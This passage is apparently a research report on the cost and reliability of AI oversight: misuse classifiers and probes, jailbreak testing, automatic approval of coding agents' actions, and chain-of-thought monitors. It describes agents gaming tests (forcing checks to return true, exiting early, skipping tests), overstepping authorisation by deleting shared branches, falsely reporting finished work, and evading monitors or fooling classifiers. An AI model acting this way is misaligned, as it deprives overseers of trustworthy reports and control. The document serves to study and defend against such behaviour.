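where f is the fraction of harmless prompts that stage one passes on. Harmless prompts are what matter for cost, because harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic.

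The second stage was a classifier as large as the guarded model, so a full check took 100% of the compute the guarded model used on the prompt. With the illustrative figures, a probe that sends 5% of prompts to the second stage brings the total to 0.1% + 5% × 100% = 5.1%. One retrained layer that sends on the same share brings it to 4.25% + 5% × 100% = 9.25%. Cascades starting with either method cut the compute needed for checking by more than a factor of ten without much loss of detection. On a compute budget below 5%, the probe did best, because the retrained layer uses 4.25% before the second stage runs.

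Nobody had yet attacked these classifiers directly. The test set included prompts that people wrote to beat other classifiers on other models, and an attacker who knew about the probe might have done better. Cascades also add a risk, because a prompt that fools the weak first stage never reaches the strong second one.

### The two-stage system

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put these ideas into a system for live use and had people attack it. They compared four designs:

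- The last-generation system was their own implementation of the 2025 design. It used a Haiku 3.5 input classifier and a smaller model to read the output.
- The exchange classifier was a single Haiku 3.5 model that read each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This made it harder to fool, but also more expensive, because a larger model now read the output.
- The two-stage cascade put a model about a third of the size in front of an exchange classifier built from Haiku 4.5.
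- The production system replaced that first stage with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it guards.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Number found | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
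| Production system | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute column gives each system's compute as a percentage of the last-generation system's. The production system's 3.5 therefore means that it uses 3.5% as much compute as the last-generation system, not that it adds 3.5% to the compute needed to run Claude. If the last-generation system added 23.7%, the production system would add 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%.

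A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer on more than five of eight test questions. The rates decrease down the table, but they are based on few discoveries. If the production system had been exactly as vulnerable as the last-generation one, testers would have found 3.7 such attacks on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds, which makes the rates harder to compare. Still, testers found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacking the production system, so the evidence suggests that it is no weaker than its predecessor and probably stronger. Being no weaker is enough for judging affordability, because it means Anthropic didn't lower the cost by accepting worse protection.

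Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, using the 2025 rate of 0.38% as the baseline. The drop is about a third when compared with the last-generation system in the table, and the two-stage cascade had a slightly lower refusal rate than the system that replaced it.

### Where the savings came from

The cascade formula reproduces most of the table. Let a full check by the second-stage classifier cost 1. In the two-stage cascade, the first stage costs a third as much and passes on about 10% of traffic:

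1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of that 0.433, or 77% of the total. The designers had already made the expensive classifier rare, so using it even less could save little. They had to make the first stage cheaper, and a probe costs almost nothing. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe in the production system passes on 5.5% of traffic:

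0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

That is about an eighth of 0.433, which matches the fall from 27.8 to 3.5 in the table.

The step from 150 to 27.8 is a factor of 5.4. The cascade explains a factor of 2.3, and the rest came from newer models and more efficient ways of running them. Cunningham and colleagues credit the newer second-stage classifier with a threefold saving, which doesn't quite fit, since 3 × 2.3 is nearly 7. The full 43-fold saving between the exchange classifier and the production system didn't require token prices to fall. A factor of about 18 came from reading 5.5% of exchanges instead of all of them.

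A probe can take over the first stage only if it is accurate enough. Cunningham and colleagues improved the probe by averaging its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd token couldn't trigger it. They also weighted training towards the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. Otherwise, the harmless opening of a conversation that later turns harmful would have been treated as harmful too. The probe stopped nearly as many attacks as a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, so the production system averages their scores when an exchange reaches the second stage.

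*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar result at Google, where probes outperformed language models used as classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In a cascade, the probe decides the cases with very high or very low scores and sends the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. By the formula, that costs 0.08 of a full check. The cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. OpenAI also screens by topic first and runs a more expensive classifier only on what that screen flags. Developers use cascades to approve coding agents' actions as well.

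When the first stage is nearly free, the cost of the whole system depends on the share of traffic that stage passes on. If that share rose from 5.5% to 20%, for instance because many biologists had signed up, the cost would rise 3.6-fold. In the older cascade, a rise from 10% to 20% would have added only 23% to the cost. So a firm whose customers work in laboratories can't assume it would get Anthropic's ratio.

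### The same classifier on a more expensive model

A second way to lower the ratio is to put the same classifier on a model that costs more to run. The discussion of *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a 2025 LessWrong post, includes an estimate of this effect for Claude Opus 4. The classifiers had added roughly 20% to the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4 cost five times as much per token, so classifiers of the same size would add about 4%, or about 10% if Opus 4 cost Anthropic only twice as much to run. The estimate corrected an earlier guess of about 1% in the same discussion.

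At list prices, the classifiers in the 2025 calculation still cost 1.6 cents per exchange, but the cost of the exchange itself rose from 6.7 cents to 33.5 cents. The classifiers' cost relative to the exchange fell from 23.8% to 4.8% because the task had become five times as expensive.

With the cheaper Opus 4.5, the same 1.6-cent check would have gone back up to 14% of the task's cost. The cascade's savings, by contrast, would remain after a price cut on either model, because they come from checking fewer exchanges in full.

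The forum estimate also helps in interpreting Anthropic's figure for the production system, which is that it adds roughly 1% to compute "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". Anthropic didn't show how it calculated this. At list prices, having Haiku 4.5 read 5.5% of exchanges would add about 1.6% to the cost of Sonnet 4.5 and only 0.3% to that of Opus 4. The difference could be explained by the second of the forum's guesses, that Opus 4 cost about twice as much to run as Sonnet, which would put the overhead at 0.8%. The probe may also pass on a larger share of Opus exchanges. Either way, the overhead is about 1% for an expensive model and may be nearer 2% for a mid-priced one.

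### When the guarded model checks itself

Anthropic has since added another layer that uses the most capable overseer available and still costs very little. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows each response with a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then writes a compact verdict on whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused.

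At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, an exchange of the average size in the 2025 sample costs 17.9 cents. Having a second copy of the model read it would cost another 15.9 cents, an overhead of 89%. But the model that wrote the answer still has the conversation in its cache, so it can reread it at the cached rate for 0.4 cents. A ten-token verdict adds 0.04 cents, which brings the overhead to about 2.5%, not counting the short instruction.

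Anthropic's own figure is lower, at under 2%, with about ten extra tokens per assessment, according to Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bangladeshi news report. The report compares this with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier system and up to 16% of compute for OpenAI's safeguards.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger and more expensive classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show how much misuse both missed.

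A 1% false positive rate is 20 times the production classifiers' refusal rate and would be far too high for a system that blocks answers. It is tolerable here because self-assessment only marks conversations for later review, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, and the real-time safeguards stay in place. Still, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false flags that a person or another system would have to review.

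Self-assessment weakens the rule that a strong overseer must be expensive, at least for misuse, where the model is checking the user and has no obvious reason to protect them. The model's assessment is much less reassuring if the worry is that it is deceptive itself. A jailbreak that misleads Claude while it answers might also mislead it during the assessment, and Anthropic acknowledges that deliberate evasion can work.

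### Did the overhead decide whether Anthropic used them?

Cunningham and colleagues write that the first system's compute overhead and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the design. They are well placed to know, but they also have reason to stress the old system's overhead because their paper presents one that uses less compute. Anthropic's actions are consistent with their claim. It shelved a prototype that used too much compute and refused too often, then spent about a year on redesigns aimed largely at reducing compute.

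In May 2025, about eight months before publishing the 1% figure, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with classifiers among its safeguards. These were part of AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier of protection in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic said it had decided to apply the protections to its next, most advanced model even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before they were required and expected to improve them through use, and neither reason depends on lower overhead.

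The refusal rates for all four systems come from live traffic, which suggests that Anthropic ran even the exchange classifier there, although it cost 50% more than the system before it. The classifier may have run at least partly in shadow mode, scoring exchanges without blocking them. If Anthropic did use it to protect users, it accepted a higher ratio in return for better security.

Anthropic's use of classifiers on Opus 4 is weaker evidence that it would accept a high overhead than the 23.7% figure suggests, because the overhead on that model was probably 4% to 10%. Anthropic may never have accepted 23.7% across most of its traffic. With the old design, the overhead would have been several times higher on a cheaper model such as Sonnet 4.5, which the production system was built to guard. Most likely, the risk of weapons misuse led Anthropic to adopt classifiers, and the overhead influenced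 their design and how widely it could use them.

When compute overhead is this low, false positives become a larger part of the cost. Suppose an answer is worth ten times what it costs to produce, and a wrongful refusal loses all of that value. Refusing 0.38% of requests then costs as much as a 3.8% overhead, about a sixth of the earlier 23.7% compute overhead. Refusing 0.05% costs as much as a 0.5% overhead, half the 1% now spent on compute.

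Refusals can also increase again when a developer becomes more worried. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, from June 2026, reports that asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a less capable model, though Anthropic soon fixed that case. Fable 5 shares the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public, and Anthropic set Fable 5's filters cautiously. The filters had become much cheaper to run by then, but they probably hindered a biologist using Fable 5 that week more than before.

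A low overhead also doesn't guarantee that a safeguard is switched on. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a gap in coverage for people working for Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

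## Automatic approval of coding agents' actions

Misuse classifiers check what a model writes, but coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also edit files, run commands and contact other computers, often with the same access as the developer who started them. Until 2026, that developer usually oversaw these actions. The agent stopped before most commands and waited for approval, so oversight used hardly any tokens but a lot of the developer's time.

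### What permission prompts cost

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove people had stopped reading. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they evidently gave plans more thought than commands.

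By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python script to run, which in practice permits nearly any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users let Codex run every command that began with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with its restrictions off. These accounts come from companies promoting a replacement for manual approval, but outside observers noticed the problem too. In April 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Code, Codex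 and Agentic Coding #7* that a lot of people had been clicking yes mostly without thinking.

Anthropic puts the number of security decisions at dozens or hundreds a day. Suppose a developer who costs $100 an hour answers 100 prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each. That takes about 17 minutes, worth $28. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* puts the average cost of Claude Code at large companies at about $13 per developer per active day. On these assumptions, manual approval has an overhead ratio of more than 200%, and lower token prices would raise that ratio. The estimate leaves out the time an agent sits idle because nobody has noticed it is waiting.

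### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026. In this mode, a classifier handles most approvals, but Claude Code first filters out the actions that don't need the classifier.

The agent can read files, search text and use other read-only tools without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, since the developer can review and undo those edits later. Actions the user has allowed through a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter, also skip the check. Claude Code suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would exempt the riskiest commands.

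In the launch version, everything else went to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a user's reference note, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 regardless of which model the agent used. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic strips out the agent's prose, which might persuade the classifier to approve something, and the results of the agent's tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Putting that text back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, so the shorter, cheaper input also worked better in this case.

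The check then has up to two stages:

1. The classifier writes a single token, to block the action or allow it, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
2. If it blocks the action, the classifier gets the same input again with a new final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Nearly all of the input comes from the cache.

The design is a cascade, like Anthropic's misuse classifiers, but its first stage is a large model reading a transcript, which costs far more than running a probe. The cascade saves money mainly because the classifier rarely writes out its reasoning.

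Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, an agent asked to clean up old branches tried to delete branches on the shared server.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
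|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage costs more because it uses extra tokens, and it lets more dangerous actions through. Its only benefit is cutting the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40. Anthropic accepts these drawbacks to avoid interrupting the work.

The 17% is about 9 misses in 52, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

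When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false positive usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

Anthropic calls the 17% a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who had carefully reviewed every action. Judging by its usage figures, the second group was probably small.

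### OpenAI's Auto-review

Before OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026, Codex already had a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands but can't use the network. In its default mode, Codex asked the user before doing anything outside the sandbox. Auto-review sends those requests to a second Codex agent instead.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

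| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied | 7 |
| Codex found a safer way to continue after a denial | 4 |
| Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone. At ten seconds each, that would have taken two hours of a person's time, compared with 30 seconds for the three stops under automatic approval. Stops were therefore 240 times fewer in this snapshot, while OpenAI's general figure is roughly 200. These numbers depend on how a team sets up its sandbox and what it uses Codex for.

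The sandbox is a first stage that needs no model, and it sends only 7.2% of actions on for review. OpenAI's user guide *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox if too many routine actions need review, for instance by adding a scratch folder that the agent may write to.

Each review is probably more expensive than one of Anthropic's single-token checks. At launch, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. It reads a compact transcript that usually includes the results of the agent's tools, and it occasionally investigates further before deciding. OpenAI has worked to reduce this cost. According to Navigara's *Charley Cunningham*, which collects the work of one Codex engineer, a change in March 2026 made Codex keep one reviewer session open across approvals to keep the cache working. The change also clears earlier decisions before each review so they can't influence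 it.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that resulted from three kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The 90.3% isn't comparable with the 83% of overeager actions that auto mode caught, because Anthropic's examples came from real sessions.

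Auto-review can't catch anything that happens inside the sandbox, and attackers hired or built by OpenAI sometimes misled it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make its requests look harmless.

### People and classifiers compared

Anthropic paid a research vendor to test 1,053 professional testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

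| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The table is calculated from totals that Anthropic published. If both a tester and the classifier had checked every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the classifier alone. In this experiment, asking a person as well would have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point and brought back every interruption.

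The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

The seller of auto mode ran this study, and the design probably made people look worse than they are. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Knowing that they were being evaluated might have made them more careful, but they didn't know what was being evaluated. A developer who sees a command that would delete the company's database may well do better than 13.6%. Still, real developers would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to reverse the ranking, which is hard to believe given a 97% approval rate.

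Anthropic's evidence from real sessions also favors auto mode, but it is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have chosen differently for risky work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all use.

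Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, was one of two outside companies that tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. It inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic had never had access to, auto mode now caught about half of those it had missed before.

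Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about auto mode's classifier, because only about one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Claude without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automatic approval. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. The new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released soon afterwards may perform differently.

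### How many tokens approval uses

Neither company appears to have published the share of tokens used to approve actions. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, mentioned a possible "small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency". In August, Anthropic referred to a small number of extra tokens per action. OpenAI has disclosed that sessions in Auto-review mode account for most of the tokens its staff use in the Codex desktop app, but that figure combines the agent's tokens with the reviewer's.

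Some users suspect that the share is large. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a customer complained that Auto-review dominated a usage chart showing 12,092 turns in a month, and asked whether the reviews counted against paid usage. The chart doesn't show how many tokens the reviews used, because it counts a short review and a long stretch of coding as one turn each. A reply suggested that the customer could go back to manual approval or loosen the rules if the reviews were using too many tokens. Loosening the rules would save tokens by reducing how much is checked.

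A rough calculation suggests what the ratio might be for auto mode and how much it depends on caching. An example session in Anthropic's guide to managing costs used Sonnet 4.6 and cost $0.55, mostly for rereading cached text. The calculation assumes that a Sonnet 4.6 classifier checked ten of the session's actions and read 10,000 tokens of instructions and transcript for each. It also assumes that the second stage ran on 8.5% of those actions and wrote 300 tokens of reasoning each time.

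| How the classifier works | Cost of ten checks | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages, first stage reads everything at full price | $0.31 | 55% |
| Two stages, 90% of the first stage's input from the cache | $0.06 | 11% |
| Same caching, but the classifier reasons about every action | $0.10 | 18% |
| A developer at $100 an hour, ten seconds per action | $2.78 | about 500% |

The token counts are guesses, and the true ratio could easily be a few times higher or lower. But "a small number of extra tokens" per action can add up to a noticeable share of a cheap session's cost, because the tokens the agent rereads are heavily discounted. As with the misuse classifiers on Opus 4, the ratio would be lower if a more expensive model did the coding.

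Even the most expensive automatic version in the table costs about a ninth as much as the developer's time. At any plausible token price, a company comparing the two on cost would pick the classifier. The choice between a classifier and no check is closer, and there the classifier's cost relative to the task could matter.

### Anthropic takes over the bill

Before August 2026, the classifier's tokens counted towards users' own usage, so a subscriber in auto mode would reach the plan's limits sooner than one who did the same work in the least safe setting, with every check off.

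On August 7, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on four plans for the classifier, and a week later it began making auto mode their default. Other customers followed in September, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Default for new interactive sessions | Who paid for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| March | Manual approval, with auto mode as a preview for Team plans | The user |
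| Mid-August | Auto mode on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | Anthropic on those plans, the customer elsewhere |
| September 19 | No change | Anthropic, by default, for API, Enterprise and cloud customers too |
| September 28 | Auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan and provider | No change |

Users and administrators who had already set a different default kept it. In December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed auto mode as the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions. Anthropic had also begun making it the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans in late October. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), three exceptions still started in manual mode in November: sessions that a script starts, sessions built with Anthropic's developer kit, and a configuration for American health-privacy law.

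Anthropic has stopped charging for the classifier's overhead, but it still has to provide the computing power and may recover the cost through its prices or usage limits. Users no longer save anything by switching the classifier off. Customers who connect directly to Anthropic and opt out of the check on its servers get a local classifier instead, which counts towards their usage, so opting out now costs them more than keeping the standard check.

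Anthropic also has commercial reasons to pay for this oversight. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories that Anthropic published, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Among Team and Enterprise customers, people who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, although keen users may have been quicker to adopt it.

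When customers pay by the token, an agent that works longer brings in more revenue. Suppose Anthropic earns 40 cents on each dollar of usage and the classifier costs it 5 cents. Its profit per dollar drops to 35 cents, so usage has to rise by about 14% to make up the difference. With a 20-cent classifier, usage would have to double. A provider can therefore afford to give away a check that removes interruptions if the check costs little relative to the work it lets customers buy. This doesn't apply to subscribers who pay a flat fee, since their extra usage costs Anthropic money.

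This fits the claim that a low overhead ratio leads to adoption, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic removed the charge and changed the default within a week, so either could explain any rise in use, and most people probably keep the default setting. Anthropic cited its safety results and fewer interruptions as reasons for the change, and didn't mention cheaper tokens.

Anthropic checked more actions once it was paying for the checks itself. On September 23, four days after it stopped charging most of the customers still paying for checks, it extended its server-side check to read-only shell commands and commands inside a sandbox. Some customers would probably have objected to paying for checks on such low-risk actions. The timing may be a coincidence, and the wider check still slows customers down, because each of those commands now has to wait for it.

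Some of the overhead also takes the form of interruptions again. Since November 6, Claude Code no longer falls back on the local classifier by default for some customers who have turned off telemetry when Anthropic's servers can't check an action. Instead, it either asks the user or refuses the action.

### Where developers still approve by hand

Before Anthropic released auto mode, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had built a cheaper version of it. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person through Slack. The engineer shelved it when auto mode came out, and now uses auto mode for all his coding. But he returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, so that he can read each review before it goes out.

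At Gusto, a software company for small businesses, about 10% of sessions after mid-May included at least one denial by the classifier. A cloud engineer there turns off auto mode and checks each action himself when Claude is changing live infrastructure. He told Vorwerck that he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. Anthropic gives similar advice for high-stakes changes to production systems. His time in these sessions may cost several times as much as the agent's tokens, but he spends it because a single bad command could take down a service that customers depend on.

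## Monitors that read a model's reasoning

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads the reasoning that an agent wrote before it acted, usually together with its actions and final answer, and looks for signs of cheating, lying or unauthorised behaviour. The monitor gives a verdict or a suspicion score, and the developer decides how high a score must be before a transcript goes to a person or a more thorough check. Anthropic, by contrast, kept the agent's own prose away from the classifier in auto mode, in case it swayed the classifier's decision.

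The reasoning is worth reading because agents often state their plans in it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to fix some code. It reasoned that a real solution would be hard and that it could make the checking function always return "true" instead. Someone who saw only the edited code would have had to work out whether the change was a trick or a mistake.

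### What one full reading costs

A language model can process many tokens of existing text at once, but it has to write new text one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each. Reading therefore uses the hardware more efficiently, and the big developers charge a fifth as much per token for reading as for writing.

Suppose an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning and actions, which costs $2. A second copy of Opus can monitor the agent by reading those tokens for 40 cents, or 20% of that cost. A model priced at a fifth of Opus's rates can read them for 8 cents, or 4%. Halving every token price halves all three costs, so the percentages stay the same.

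These figures cover only the text that the agent wrote. The agent also pays to read files and instructions, which the monitor may need to read as well. They also leave out the monitor's own writing. If p is the monitor's price per token as a fraction of the agent's, and w is the number of tokens the monitor writes for each token the agent wrote, then

monitoring cost ÷ cost of the agent's writing = p × (0.2 + w)

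For a one-word verdict, w is practically zero. If the monitor reasons a tenth as long as the agent, an equally priced monitor costs 30% and one at a fifth of the price costs 6%. GPT-6 Luna costs an eightieth as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, so it could write almost 16 tokens for each of Astra's before it cost as much as having a second Astra read the output once.

The cost also depends on how often the monitor reads. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) marked the stretch of each harmful transcript between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completed the harm. The median stretch was 10 messages when a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and 2 messages for prompt injections. A monitor that reads only the finished transcript will usually be too late to prevent the harm in either case.

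The table is based on the earlier example of an agent that adds 2,000 tokens to its history in each of 100 rounds, assuming that cached input costs a twentieth of the normal rate, as it does for GPT-6.2 Sol, and that all the repeated text is still in the cache.

| When the monitor reads | Tokens read | Cost relative to one final reading, no cache | With cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 200,000 | 1 | 1 |
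| Whole history, every 10 rounds | 1.1 million | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Whole history, every round | 10.1 million | 50.5 | 3.5 |

A monitor that starts at 4% would cost about 200% if it reread everything each round without caching, and about 14% with caching. Reading only the newest message is cheaper still, but the monitor can then miss a plan that builds up slowly. Reading more often doesn't guarantee well-timed flags either, since all 17 monitor set-ups that Pramod and colleagues tested were poor at flagging the split-up requests at the right moment.

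### How strong the monitor has to be

In March 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reported that one language model could catch another cheating by reading its reasoning. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than reasoning models such as o3-mini. The agent in the main experiment was an unreleased model that OpenAI was still training. It came from the same family as o3-mini and was stronger.

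This agent had learned two tricks for passing coding tests without doing the work. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error so that the tests were skipped. Both were easy to find afterwards with a text search, so Baker and colleagues could count how many uses of them GPT-4o had caught.

| What GPT-4o could read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall |
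|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

About 77% of the flags from the monitor that read the reasoning were for one of these two tricks, compared with 81% for the other monitor. Some of the remaining flags were for other kinds of cheating, so the lower share doesn't necessarily mean a higher false positive rate. The bigger limitation is that the two tricks were crude and appeared in nearly every training environment. OpenAI's researchers noticed the early exits at about the same time as the monitor flagged them.

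In January 2026, METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* reported that models able to complete longer tasks were better both at monitoring and at carrying out a secret side task unnoticed. When the monitor couldn't read the agent's reasoning, the gap in ability between the two models seemed to predict how often the agent completed the side task unnoticed. Oversight is expensive in that case because the monitor has to improve as fast as the model it oversees.

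Access to the reasoning can make up for a lot of this. It raised monitors' catch rate on GPT-5's side tasks by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors already caught its side tasks very often without the summaries.

So a cheap, weak monitor may be good enough as long as the agent's reasoning is candid. That is becoming less safe to assume. OpenAI's latest system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the company's newest top model evades such monitors better than the previous one in some tests.

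### Measuring monitorability

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, made the most thorough attempt to measure how well this kind of oversight works. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some specified property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The reasoning doesn't have to be a complete account of how the model reached its answer. It only has to contain enough for the monitor to get the prediction right. Their score is

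g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of clean cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

Guan and colleagues chose this score because more common measures change with how often the agent misbehaves, which makes it hard to compare two agents fairly. But a firm that pays to investigate flags needs to know how often agents misbehave. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of runs with misbehaviour and 99% of runs without it scores 0.98. If one run in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, that monitor will still raise about ten false alarms for every real one.

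The suite has 13 evaluations, and they establish the truth in three ways:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, for instance by adding a hint that the answer is D. If the agent's answers shift towards D, the monitor should find evidence that the hint influenced them.
- Process tests use problems that experts believe have only a few possible routes to a solution. If the agent gets the right answer, the monitor should be able to tell that it took one of those routes.
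- Outcome tests rely on what happened. If a coding task is impossible and the agent's code passes the tests anyway, the agent must have cheated.

In the hint tests, some agents would have answered D anyway. Suppose an agent picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or about 71% of the D answers, so a monitor gets the maximum sensitivity score if it flags at least 71% of them. In Guan and colleagues' worked example, the agent follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the real share is 94%. The score can therefore overrate a monitor that misses some cases. It is also unreliable when a hint has almost no effect, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same score, leaves out tests where the change alters fewer than 5% of answers.

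Most of the experiments used GPT-5 Thinking at a high reasoning setting as the monitor. It was as strong as any of the agents it monitored, so the main results show what an expensive monitor can do. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only actions and answers, and a monitor that read everything generally did best. Monitorability was fairly high for agents that reasoned at medium or high effort and quite low for those that reasoned briefly.

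The monitors failed most clearly on tasks where the agent's tools were broken and the agent pretended to have finished. That lie takes no planning, so the agent's reasoning sometimes contained no trace of it. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have made OpenAI's agents look easier to monitor than other companies' agents.

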